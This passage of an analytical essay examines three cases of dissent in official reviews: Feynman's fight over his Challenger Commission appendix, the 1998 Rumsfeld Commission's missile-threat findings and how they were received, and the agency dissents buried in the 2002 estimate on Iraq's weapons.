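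He also found that NASA had relaxed its rules as the engines fell short of them. Under the original rule, which followed civil aviation practice, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the operating time NASA wanted to certify. Inspectors later found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Under the old rule the limit should have been about half that, or less, but NASA set it at 1,375. Officials called this conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. The two others that ran at least as long had a total of 17 cracked blades. Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

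Feynman was more favorable about the flight software, and judged the checking of it "of the highest quality." Programmers checked each new line of code, then each module, then the whole system. A separate group then tested the result as a suspicious customer would. Any error found at this stage was serious, and there had been only about six. Feynman opposed management's suggestions to cut the tests to save money. He was less impressed by the sensors that supplied the computers with data.

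The software testers had the adversarial role that Israel gave its review office, but they could prove their objections much more easily. A tester who suspects an error can run the program and show everyone the wrong answer, while an intelligence reviewer who expects a war usually has to wait to see whether it happens. Feynman's praise also makes his criticism more credible, since he applied the same method to three systems and did not condemn them all.

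### The price of a signature

Feynman sent his findings to Alton Keel, the commission's executive officer, who said he would show them to everyone. By Feynman's account, none of the commissioners he asked had seen them until he complained. They liked the findings but spent much of their meeting time on wording and punctuation, and never discussed them properly. Some members wanted the findings in the main report. Feynman agreed to an appendix, and Keel then marked whole sections for deletion because they repeated the report.

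A second dispute began after the last meeting, when the commission had settled on nine recommendations. Rogers proposed a tenth, which "strongly recommends" that the administration and the nation continue to support NASA. Feynman objected that the commission had never discussed this and had no mandate to do so. He thought it resembled the NASA briefings that listed serious faults in the seals and then concluded that it was safe to fly. Rogers told Feynman that the other commissioners had outvoted him by telephone. Feynman called three of them, and two had not heard of the recommendation.

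Feynman then sent Rogers a telegram asking him to take Feynman's name off the report unless Rogers dropped the tenth recommendation and printed the appendix without further changes. Rogers and Keel had asked Kutyna to mediate. Kutyna told Feynman privately that he was on his side, then went through their arguments. One was that they would withdraw the offer of an appendix, which did not worry Feynman because he could publish the text himself. In the end he let the praise stand as a "concluding thought" in which the commission merely "urges" support. Feynman says he refused when Keel later asked for "strongly urges".

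Feynman told a milder story at the time. On The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour on 9 June 1986, the day the report came out, he called accounts of a clash "terribly exaggerated", said he had accepted a change to one badly written sentence, and agreed that the report was unanimous. He had just made a bargain that depended on appearing united, while in his 1987 lecture he was telling a good story against officials. The terms of the telegram rest on his word, but the central facts do not depend on either version. The programme's correspondent reported that the recommendation had become a concluding thought after Feynman objected, and Physics Today reported that he admitted refusing to sign.

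According to Physics Today, Arthur Walker, another physicist on the commission, said Rogers feared that a combative report would unite people at NASA in defending its practices. Rogers also wanted to avoid the kind of controversy that followed the Warren Commission's inquiry into President Kennedy's assassination. Several members objected to the strong tone of Feynman's text, but others persuaded Rogers to print it.

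Feynman had no right to a footnote, so he had to bargain with his signature. Unanimity gives an outside commission much of its authority, as it later did for the Rumsfeld Commission of 1998, and news coverage would have focused on one famous missing name. Rogers had already had to assure reporters in May that the test pilot Chuck Yeager's name would be on the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeager*.

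Feynman's threat not to sign the report worked partly because he had a professorship and an audience. Kutyna answered to the Air Force, and Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, still worked for NASA. A member with the same evidence might have signed to protect their career.

Feynman kept his appendix, but the paragraph praising NASA stayed in the report under another heading. On the evening of publication, Harrison Schmitt, a former astronaut and senator, commended the paragraph on television and took its word "support" to mean enough money and staff. The appendices appeared after the main report, so Feynman released his at a news conference at Caltech the next day.

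Feynman denied that his appendix was a dissent, though Caltech (1987) called it "a sort of dissenting opinion". It was closer to a concurring opinion, in which a judge accepts the verdict but gives separate reasons, because Feynman accepted the commission's account of the accident and most of its advice.

### The shuttle's final record

Columbia broke apart on re-entry in February 2003, and NASA ended the programme in 2011, according to Nautilus. By then the shuttles had flown 135 times and NASA had lost two of them with their crews, or about one loss in 68 flights. Feynman wrote after the first loss, so the fairer test is the 110 flights that followed, in which NASA lost one shuttle. His estimate of about 1% implied 1.1 losses in those flights, while management's implied about 0.001.

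The close match is partly luck, because Feynman was describing the shuttle of 1986 and NASA made it safer afterwards. In 2011 NASA's safety analysts used thirty years of experience to recalculate the risk of the early flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives their results, as reported by *Florida Today*: 1 in 9 for each of the first 9 missions, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. By those figures, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights and had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 safely.

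By this recalculation, the engineers' estimate of the early risk was about ten times too low, and management's about ten thousand times too low. The shuttle programme's manager said in 2011 that nobody could have known the real risk at the time. Yet Ullian's full record, doubled for the shuttle's two boosters, gave a risk of about 1 in 12. Feynman had set aside the early failures of new designs, but after 24 flights the shuttle was still a new design. The comparison with the recalculated risk is rough because the recalculation covered every cause of loss and came from a model built with hindsight.

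Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes, and fell substantially only after the accidents. This supports Feynman's argument that flying safely with the O-ring fault had not made it any less dangerous.

### What the commission had already said

The main report itself criticized NASA. It included chapters on "an accident rooted in history", the "silent safety program" and "pressures on the system". The commissioners traced warnings about the joint back to 1977 and reported that engineers had opposed the launch. They recommended a new joint design and a realistic launch schedule, and told NASA to review parts of its risk assessment.

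Feynman's appendix added figures and evidence that the problems extended beyond the boosters. He accused NASA's management of exaggerating the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* (1986) highlighted his two possible explanations, that officials had misled people to protect their funding or had fooled themselves. He did not claim to know which was correct.

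The Rogers Commission wrote in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that those who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings and would probably have waited if they had known all the facts. That calls for better reporting, but Feynman's appendix also points to a different remedy. Although he agreed that information was not reaching the top, he also showed that some officials knew about the erosion and the cracks and found reasons to discount them, and better reporting would not have corrected a false safety factor.

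Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator until 1984, disputed Feynman's theory that senior people had not wanted to hear bad news. He told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour that he had known of the seal problem and had ordered a full review of it in April 1984, shortly before he left. The shuttle kept flying during the review, which took 15 months.

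## The Rumsfeld Commission on the missile threat, 1998

In November 1995 the American intelligence agencies completed NIE 95-19, an estimate of the missiles that might threaten North America over the next fifteen years. They judged that no country outside the five declared nuclear powers would develop or otherwise acquire a ballistic missile able to reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states in that time. The Clinton administration used the judgment as a reason to put off a national missile defence, which many Republicans in Congress wanted to build quickly. Congress responded with three reviews in under three years. The last was a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. It asked what hostile countries could do rather than what they were likely to do, and its findings changed how the agencies wrote about missiles.

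### Two reviews of the 1995 estimate

Two senators suggested on the Senate floor that the White House had influenced the estimate. Jon Kyl, a Republican, voiced the suspicion more cautiously at a hearing. He argued that the facts did not seem to have changed since the agencies last wrote on the subject in 1993, so their method must have changed (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Intelligence Analysis of the Long Range Missile Threat to the United States*, 1997).

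The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared NIE 95-19 with two estimates from 1993. GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) objected that NIE 95-19 stated its main judgment as a certainty, while elsewhere acknowledging substantial uncertainties and gaps in the intelligence. The estimate gave odds for almost none of its other key judgments. It also did not label its critical assumptions, such as that no country with intercontinental missiles would sell one, or explore what would follow if an assumption proved wrong.

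The auditors also counted dissents. NIE 95-19 had twelve, mostly on technical points, and none appeared in the key judgments. One of the 1993 estimates had 23, including two fundamental disagreements in the key judgments. In the body of that estimate, one department gave an alternative view of intercontinental missile development that closely resembled the main judgment of 1995. A minority opinion had apparently become the agreed one within two years. The change Kyl noticed could therefore have happened without White House pressure, but the auditors could not establish whether it had, because the Director of Central Intelligence refused to let them question the officials responsible.

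Congress had also required the director to commission an outside review. Robert Gates, a former director, chaired the panel, which reported in December 1996. According to the declassified text, the CIA's *Missile Threats* (1996), the panel found no evidence of politicisation but called the estimate "politically naive". Senior managers had failed to warn the analysts how much others would use their paper for political purposes. The analysts had finished it in haste after months of delay and the loss of the original drafter. The panel thought it "foolish from every possible perspective" to say so little about Alaska and Hawaii.

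On the main question, however, Gates's panel thought the agencies had a stronger case than their estimate presented. China had taken more than twenty years to develop an intercontinental missile, and India more than fifteen to develop a satellite launcher. A country that secretly bought all the parts would still have to make them work together, which would take a long time even with foreign engineers. The panel concluded that the United States was unlikely to face an intercontinental missile developed and tested by a Third World country before 2010, even with foreign help. This is compatible with the auditors' complaint of overconfidence, because the auditors had judged only the text of the estimate, while the panel had seen the evidence behind it.

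The panel did find one serious flaw in the reasoning, which was that the analysts treated motive inconsistently. They largely ignored what North Korea or Iran might want from a long-range ballistic missile because they thought such a missile was technically out of reach. But they dismissed the threat of cruise missiles fired from a ship near the American coast because they saw no motive for it, even though they accepted that a country could do it. The panel asked for a standing "Red Team" of technically inventive people to look for ways a threat might arrive before 2010.

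The Republican congressman Curt Weldon complained in *Letter from Weldon to Gates* that the panel had never heard from the members who alleged politicisation. The Senate committee's staff had also investigated the charge and found no politicisation, but some members objected to publishing their report. Bob Kerrey, the committee's senior Democrat, remarked that those members might have been keener to circulate the report if it had found politicisation.

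### Nine commissioners and a unanimous report

The commission's nine members were nominated by congressional leaders of both parties and appointed by the Director of Central Intelligence.

 

Republicans chose six of the commission's members. According to Greg Thielmann, who had run the INR office that followed missile programmes, this broke with the custom of naming members in proportion to the parties. His *Rumsfeld Reprise* (2003) presents the commission as a second attempt to get the answer that Gates had not given. The timing only partly supports him, because the same defence act had ordered both inquiries before Gates reported, but the commission did not begin work until about January 1998.

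Some members had known positions. Paul Wolfowitz had advised Team B in 1976, and James Woolsey, a former Director of Central Intelligence, had already criticised NIE 95-19. But the commission also included Richard Garwin, a physicist who opposed the national missile defence then under discussion, and Lee Butler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces and later publicly attacked American nuclear policy. Agreement among these people was better evidence than agreement among the members of Team B, whom the organisers had picked for their shared pessimism.

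The commissioners had about six months and unusually wide access to secret material, including files closed to most analysts. They wrote a 307-page classified report and published a summary on 15 July 1998. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Commission* (1998) notes that they still differed about how to respond to the threat, a question Congress had not asked them. They agreed on the threat itself and on recommending that the government review every policy that relied on long warning.

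The commission's best-known finding was that North Korea and Iran could each do enormous damage to American territory "within about five years" of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. For several of those years, the United States might not know about the decision. According to Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1999) testimony, the commissioners later cut Iraq's ten years to five.

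### From "likely" to "could"

The agencies usually projected forward from what they knew a country had built and tested, while the commissioners started with a finished missile and asked what the country still had to do to build it, and what routes it could take. They paid attention to inputs, such as foreign experts, imported parts, the urgency of construction and the burden a government would accept to hide its work, which can appear years before outputs such as flight tests. The commissioners claimed that assessments limited to known facts had lagged behind the real state of important programmes by two to eight years.

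North Korea had deployed the No Dong, a missile with a range of 1,300 km, after what the commissioners believed was a single successful test, although American analysts had expected a regular series of tests. In April 1998 Pakistan tested its own version of the No Dong, a step nobody could have predicted from its earlier work. Russia was helping Iran, and the countries receiving help had begun to trade with one another. The commissioners concluded that foreign assistance was no longer a "wild card" but often the preferred way to build a missile.

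Gates's panel had also considered foreign help and still thought 2010 was too early. The two groups disagreed about how much time that help would save. Buying parts would save most of the time if making them were the slow stage, but the panel believed the slow stage was fitting them together. The commissioners replied, in effect, that a government willing to accept a few inaccurate and unreliable missiles could skip much of the testing that had taken the United States and the Soviet Union so long.

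The commission and the agencies could both have been right about the same country. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a government has decided to build an intercontinental missile, and a 50% chance that it would succeed within five years of deciding. The chance of it having the missile in five years is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, which makes that outcome possible but unlikely. An official choosing whether to spend billions on a defence needs both probabilities, and the published summary gave neither.

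The documents also covered different territory and set different thresholds:

| Document | Territory | What counted as a threat | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 95-19, 1995 | Canada and 48 states | A missile in operation | None from a new country by 2010 |
| Gates panel, 1996 | United States | A missile developed at home and tested | Unlikely before 2010 |
| Commission, 1998 | All 50 states | Ability to cause major destruction | Possible about five years after a decision |
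| 1999 estimate | United States | First successful flight test | Likely from North Korea and probably from Iran by 2015 |

Parts of Alaska are about 5,000 km from North Korea, according to the GAO, so a missile could threaten an American state without coming near the territory that NIE 95-19 covered.

The commission was unanimous about what could happen, which is also easier to agree on than what is likely to happen. Robert Walpole, who supervised the next estimate, told the Senate that analysts agreed more about what countries could do than about what they were likely to do. In a later estimate that the Acronym Institute reprinted, all the agencies accepted that Iraq could test intercontinental missile designs before 2015 if the United Nations lifted its restrictions. They disagreed about whether it would, though most thought it unlikely.

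### The side letter on analysts

In October 1998 the commissioners sent Congress and the intelligence agencies a classified letter about the quality of the analysis they had reviewed. In the public version, the Rumsfeld Commission (1999) wrote that many analysts had been unwilling to make estimates that went beyond the hard evidence, which kept them from developing and testing other explanations of what a country was doing. The commissioners wanted analysts to write down several hypotheses, list the signs to expect if each were true, and direct satellites and other collectors to look for them.

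The commissioners also wanted collectors to seek evidence that would disprove a hypothesis. They distinguished the "highly ambiguous absence of evidence" from specific evidence that something is absent. During the missile-gap dispute, the Army and the Air Force had argued about what a search that found nothing meant. Analysts would have learned more from the same search if they had specified beforehand what a large Soviet force would look like and where it should be visible.

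Information about missiles was kept in separate secret compartments, and few analysts had access to all of them. The commissioners once invited a dozen or more analysts to compare several countries' programmes, and found that hardly any of them had seen the same information as the commissioners. After a separate two-hour briefing, a manager waited for the briefers to leave and then explained that most of what they had said was wrong. An agency can object only to evidence it has seen, so the compartments may have kept some disagreements from surfacing.

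In January 1999, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, said that in response, the main drafters of estimates would have access to all the relevant compartments, and outside experts and former commissioners would help with the annual missile review. His staff were also studying how to expand competitive analysis and red teams.

The commissioners did not consistently follow their own advice. They urged analysts to consider alternative hypotheses, but in the published summary they asserted that North Korea and Iran each placed "a high priority on threatening U.S. territory". They conceded that the programmes might be aimed at regional adversaries for now, but did not present the alternative that both countries mainly wanted missiles to deter their neighbours.

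### The chiefs' reply and the North Korean rocket

On the day the summary came out, Tenet defended the agencies' longer timetable in a letter to members of Congress. He wrote that the evidence supported the timetable and that outside experts had reviewed it, according to Cerniello's *Rumsfeld Panel Releases Report on Missile Threat to U.S.* But he added that where evidence was limited and the stakes were high, "we need to keep challenging our assumptions". On 24 August General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Senator James Inhofe that the military chiefs remained confident they would get the necessary warning if a hostile state developed and deployed its own intercontinental missile.

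A week later, on 31 August, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over the Pacific. American analysts had expected a two-stage missile, but a few days after the flight they learned that the rocket had a third stage, which North Korea had used in a failed attempt to put a small satellite into orbit. The surprise made the commission seem prescient and the chiefs' confidence misplaced.

The launch was mixed evidence for the commission's view. Walpole told the Senate that in 1994 the agencies had given five years' warning of North Korea's effort to acquire an intercontinental missile. They had predicted test flights of the Taepo Dong-1 and its larger successor, the Taepo Dong-2, years too early. They had been roughly right about when North Korea would have a rocket that could carry a small payload to intercontinental range, but wrong about which rocket it would be. The commissioners were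 right that analysts could miss an important technical step, but in this case the government had still been warned of the programme.

### How the 1999 estimate moved the threshold

The agencies changed their method in the next full estimate, of September 1999, as Walpole (1999) explained in *Prepared Testimony by Robert Walpole Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing*. They extended the forecast from 2010 to 2015 and described both what countries could do and what they were likely to do. They also dated a threat from a missile's first successful flight test, which they called "initial threat availability", instead of from its deployment.

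Walpole had a reasonable argument for the new threshold. A government that wants to frighten the United States might need only one or two missiles, and might threaten to use them after a single test, so analysts who waited for a regular deployment would warn too late. But he acknowledged that the change by itself brought the projected threats forward by a few years. A reader comparing the estimate with its predecessor could easily mistake the new definition for faster progress in North Korea or Iran.

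The agencies wrote near the top of the public summary that North Korea could convert the Taepo Dong-1 rocket into a missile able to carry a light payload to the United States. Walpole testified that a heat-resistant re-entry vehicle would take up about two-thirds of the payload's weight, probably leaving too little for an early nuclear weapon. He also thought North Korea was much more likely to arm the Taepo Dong-2. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an advocate of missile defence, had already told the hearing that North Korea could "right now" convert the Taepo Dong-1 to drop anthrax on the United States.

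One agency objected that this emphasis on what countries "could" develop gave implausible developments more credence than they deserved. Walpole reported the objection without naming the agency, but it was probably INR, which Thielmann describes as the only intelligence office to dissent publicly on these themes. In February 2001 INR's Thomas Fingar told the Senate that, of the states seeking long-range missiles, only North Korea could threaten American territory in that decade, and only if it ended a pause in its tests. Fingar did not dispute the engineering, and his forecast was specific enough for senators to check later.

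The agencies recorded another disagreement clearly. Some analysts thought Iran likely to test an intercontinental missile before 2010 and very likely before 2015. Others put the odds at 50% or lower before 2010 and above 50% before 2015, while a third group put them below 50% even before 2015. These ranges were far more informative than the statement that Iran could test such a missile in the next few years. Thielmann complains, however, that the public summary put the differences over likelihood well after the warnings of what was possible.

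Rumsfeld faxed Walpole that the estimate was very good, though he had so far read only the unclassified version. When asked how it compared with the commission's report, Walpole replied that the agencies' dates for what countries could do were probably even earlier than the commission's.

### The forecasts against the calendar

Five years after the commission reported, none of the countries it had warned about had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental missile. Thielmann concluded that the commissioners had been "spectacularly wrong" about their main premise. He was writing just after the invasion of Iraq, when Rumsfeld was back at the Pentagon, and he had spent years in the bureau that disagreed with the commission's approach. The later record supports much of his criticism, although some of the commissioners' narrower warnings proved accurate.

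| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| NIE 95-19: no new missile able to reach the 48 states by 2010 | None; North Korean launches in 2006 and 2009 failed |
| Commission: Iran could test the medium-range Shahab-3 at any time | Iran tested it within days |
| Commission: North Korea could strike within about five years of a decision | First intercontinental missile flight in July 2017 |
| 1999 estimate: North Korea would probably test the Taepo Dong-2 that year, barring political delay | First test in July 2006 |
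| 1999 estimate: Iran likely to test a satellite launcher by 2010 | Iran put a satellite into orbit in 2009 |
| 1999 estimate: three views on an Iranian intercontinental missile test by 2015 | No test by then |
| INR, 2001: only North Korea could threaten American territory that decade, if it resumed tests | It resumed tests, but its long-range launches failed |

The widely criticized NIE 95-19 gave the most accurate forecast for 2010, but its wording was still at fault. An estimate that put the chance of a new missile at 10% would have fitted the outcome equally well and given Congress a better idea of the risk it was taking. INR's forecast also held, and Fingar had stated the main condition on which it depended.

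North Korea announced its pause in September 1999, which helps to explain why the Taepo Dong-2 did not fly that year. North Korea first launched one in July 2006, and it failed in less than a minute. A launch in April 2009 flew much farther but did not reach orbit. North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012 and first flew an intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14, in July 2017, nineteen years after the commission's report. This slow progress fits the Gates panel's view that assembling a working missile was the hard part.

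Iran has moved more slowly still. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran had no intercontinental missiles but could use its space-launch technology to develop a militarily viable one by 2035 if it decided to. That estimate gave Iran about ten years, even though it had already launched satellites, while the commission's 1998 estimate had given it about five. The comparison is not exact, because a militarily viable missile is a higher standard than a first flight.

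### A warning with a condition

The commission's claim can be defended because it was conditional. It said that North Korea and Iran could each have an intercontinental missile about five years after deciding to build one, not that either would have one by 2003. If a government never made that decision, the absence of a missile does not refute the claim.

This defence works better for Iran than for North Korea. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency still described Iran's decision as a future one. But the commissioners themselves said in 1998 that North Korea was already "working hard" on the Taepo Dong-2, and they believed the missile could be ready to deploy soon after one successful test. North Korea's pause in testing explains some of the delay, but not the failures after testing resumed.

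The defence also means that almost no outcome can count against the forecast unless analysts can date the decision independently. The commissioners had warned that a decision might stay secret for years, so if a missile appears soon, they can infer that the government decided early enough, and if none appears, that it had not yet decided. Thielmann therefore concluded only tentatively that the commission had been wrong about these countries' intentions, their speed, or both.

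The condition had little effect on how Congress used the report. On the day the report appeared, Floyd Spence, who chaired the House committee on national security, cited it as support for committing to missile defences as soon as possible, and Weldon made the same argument. Thielmann credits the report and the North Korean launch with giving missile defence much of its momentum. Republicans had been pressing for missile defence since at least 1995, so the commission strengthened an existing campaign. In his first year in office, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences, and the treaty lapsed six months later.

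Garwin had signed the report, but about two weeks after publication he wrote in the New York Times that he was alarmed to see people treat its findings as support for a national missile defence. His reasons were technical and predated the commission. Garwin's *National Missile Defense Questions* (1997) had argued that any country able to build an intercontinental missile and a nuclear warhead could also hide the warhead inside a large balloon, which would defeat interceptors designed to hit it in space. He thought it much easier to destroy a missile while its engines were still burning, and ships could get close enough to North Korea to try.

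## The dissents in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, while President George W. Bush was asking Congress to authorize war against Iraq, four Democratic senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American intelligence agencies had never written one on that subject alone. They finished it in three weeks and included dissents from the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR), the Energy Department and Air Force intelligence. After the invasion, inspectors found that each dissenter had been closer to the truth than the majority. They also found no biological weapons and no substantial stock of chemical ones, although no agency had disputed that Iraq had both.

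### Three weeks in September

Richard Durbin, the first of the senators to write, wanted a "coordinated, consensus document" and an unclassified summary for the public, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. Such a paper normally takes months. The committee had asked in July for an estimate that would have covered Iraq's weapons, which might have given the official in charge that much time, but the CIA's congressional office never told him of the request, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report.

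The agencies held one long coordination session instead of several rounds. A standing committee of nuclear specialists, which could have examined the main technical dispute, never met to discuss it. An Energy Department analyst told the senators that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur", but a colleague thought the result was fair because the text included the department's position. Both inquiries concluded that more time would not have changed the main judgments, and most of the analysts agreed.

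### The aluminium tubes

The dispute had begun in the spring of 2001, when the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. They obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas. The CIA concluded that the tubes were probably rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate out the slightly lighter atoms needed for a bomb. The Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, thought Iraq more likely wanted them as casings for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

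The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) argued that the tubes' alloy, price and strict manufacturing tolerances were excessive for a disposable rocket. They found similarities to two centrifuge designs from the early 1960s, and thought Iraq would build the centrifuge it could rather than the best one. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons, told them that the tubes were poor rocket casings. Analysts also remembered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

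The Energy Department's specialists objected that the tubes were too narrow for centrifuges and their walls too thick. Iraq's best centrifuge before 1991 could separate four to five times as much uranium as one made from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these weaker centrifuges to produce material for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had operated. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, the department's experts pointed out that so many centrifuges would need hundreds of thousands of other specialised parts, which Iraq had not tried to buy.

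The case for rockets was simpler. In 1996 Iraq had told international inspectors about the Nasser 81, a rocket whose casings had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as the tubes. Energy published the measurements in August 2001, but the Army centre's two rocket analysts said they had never received them. The price was also consistent with rockets. Iraq was paying up to $17.50 a tube, and an American manufacturer quoted Energy $19.27 for one with looser tolerances.

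In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications for the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story and suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the disagreement among American agencies. The CIA was thus treating the dissent as a reason to distrust the explanation that the dissenters favoured. INR drew the opposite conclusion from Iraq's behaviour because it thought the buyers had made unusually little effort at secrecy for people building a bomb.

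Still, the majority had noticed that the tolerances for the aluminium tubes were stricter than Iraq's earlier rockets had needed. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, traced this to the rocket engineers, who had a demanding boss and tightened the specifications in the hope of making their rockets more accurate. Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminium shafts with a larger diameter, better suited to centrifuges, and was using them in its rocket programme.

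### How Energy voted for the programme

The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. It pointed to attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA and DIA cited most of the same evidence, but would not have reached their conclusion without the tubes.

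| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough by itself? | Had the programme restarted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR | No | No | Not shown |

Anyone who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of everything else would have agreed with INR. But the agencies counted only conclusions, so Energy and the CIA were part of the same majority even though their arguments were incompatible. The commission thought that setting out each agency's reasoning separately might have exposed the problem.

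The Department of Energy could logically reject one piece of evidence and rely on the rest, but the rest was weak. The department conceded that nothing tied the magnets to a nuclear programme, and no other agency gave much weight to the African reports. At the coordination meeting, the official in charge of the estimate questioned the department about its position and still could not follow the logic. The department's representative denied any political pressure, but told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

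That decision weakened the Energy Department's dissent. In 2004 The New York Times asked why the administration had relied on disputed evidence. Officials answered that the agencies, including Energy, had largely agreed that the nuclear programme was under way again.

INR was more consistent. In its alternative view, printed in the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), it disputed the majority's confidence about the nuclear programme as a whole. It said that Iraq might be making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons but that the evidence was "inadequate to support such a judgment". It also disagreed about the purpose of the tubes, which it thought were "far more likely" to be for something else, probably rockets. It refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb, while the majority gave 2007 to 2009.

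INR called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", and in October 2002 it warned the other agencies that the documents behind a supposed deal with Niger might be fake. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for several months. Bush repeated the allegation in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government. One of the documents mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it received them.

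### The Air Force on drones

Most agencies judged that Iraq was developing small unmanned aircraft, "probably" to spread biological agents. Iraq had admitted trying to convert a MiG-21 fighter for that purpose before 1991. Analysts inferred that a later project with a training jet had succeeded the MiG-21 project, and that the small drones had succeeded the jet after it ran into trouble in 2000. If each inference had a 70% chance of being right, the chance that both were right was 49%. Only one human source had reported that the small drones were for chemical or biological weapons.

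The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented because he thought the drones were too small to be suitable for carrying such agents and were mainly for reconnaissance, though he accepted that any drone could carry them. The equipment Iraq had been trying to buy also suggested reconnaissance. The CIA had discussed other missions for the drones in a 2001 paper, but its analysts gave them little attention in the estimate because they were writing about delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. An INR analyst also disagreed with the majority. When the Senate Intelligence Committee asked why he had not joined the Air Force's dissent, he said it was "probably an example of the speed of the process".

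Haste also helped preserve a claim that some CIA analysts had begun to doubt. The agencies wrote that Iraq's attempt to buy mapping software that covered the United States "strongly" suggested an interest in attacking American territory. The buyer said he had ordered it by mistake with a set of autopilots. A CIA analyst at first thought he was lying, then found that an old version of the seller's website supported his story. Several analysts wanted to tone down the wording, but the director, George Tenet, learned of their concerns only after the agency heads had finished their meeting, and he left "strongly" in. On 7 October Bush warned in a speech in Cincinnati that Iraq was exploring ways to use drones against the United States. By March 2003 the CIA was telling policymakers that this was an open question.

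### Ninety pages, one page and a public version

Most of the dissents were fairly easy to find in the classified estimate. Its first paragraph directed readers to INR's alternative view at the end of the key judgments, where INR explained its reasons in two paragraphs. The Air Force's dissent was two sentences under the passage on drones, and the Energy Department's was a single sentence in brackets. INR's doubts about African uranium were much harder to find because they were in an annex, on page 84.

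National Journal (2006) reported that aides gave the president a one-page summary of the estimate in early October. The summary included INR and Energy's view that the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons, and INR's view that Iraq's nuclear effort was limited at most. The dissent on the tubes therefore reached the president, who would decide on the war, although one page left little room for the reasons behind it.

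He also received short articles on Iraq in his daily intelligence brief. The commission found that these often failed to mention uncertainty, carried headlines more alarming than the text, and cited several reports without making clear that they depended heavily on one source. By the time the summary arrived, the briefs may already have made the nuclear case seem stronger than it was.

The CIA published the public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), in the same month as the classified estimate. The White House had asked for it in May, before anyone requested the estimate, so it did not begin as a summary. The drafters later tried to make the two consistent.

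| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden programmes | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" | "Baghdad hides large portions" |
| Gaps in the evidence | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | Not in the key judgments; later attributed to Iraqi concealment |
| Nuclear programme | "most agencies", with INR's reasons for disagreeing | "most analysts" |
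| Tubes | Energy and INR named as dissenters | "some believe" they were for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Air Force named, with its reason | "most analysts" |

The public could therefore learn that some people disagreed, but not that they included the government's own nuclear laboratories or, on a question about aircraft, the Air Force. "Most analysts" suggests that only a few individuals had doubts. The classified wording had the same fault to a lesser degree. One senior official complained to the commission that in such estimates the FBI's vote counts as much as the Energy Department's, even on a nuclear question.

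Of everything in the white paper, the Senate committee criticized this systematic rewriting most sharply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. One of its examples was a passage on chemical stocks that began "Although we have little specific information" in the classified text.

Members of Congress could read the classified estimate before they voted, but few senators seem to have done so. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that only six had read it, citing a log they had to sign. A spokeswoman for the committee's chairman later said no record existed, according to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. Jackson, of the website FactCheck.org, also gives a count of 22 but suspects it is inflated because senators would be embarrassed to admit they had not read the estimate. Hillary Clinton and John McCain, who both voted for the war, are among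 those who did admit it.

Bob Graham, the committee's chairman and one of the four who had requested the estimate, cited the State and Energy dissents when he voted against the war, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. Jay Rockefeller, who had also read the estimate, voted in favour. The resolution passed the Senate by 77 votes to 23 and the House by 296 to 133.

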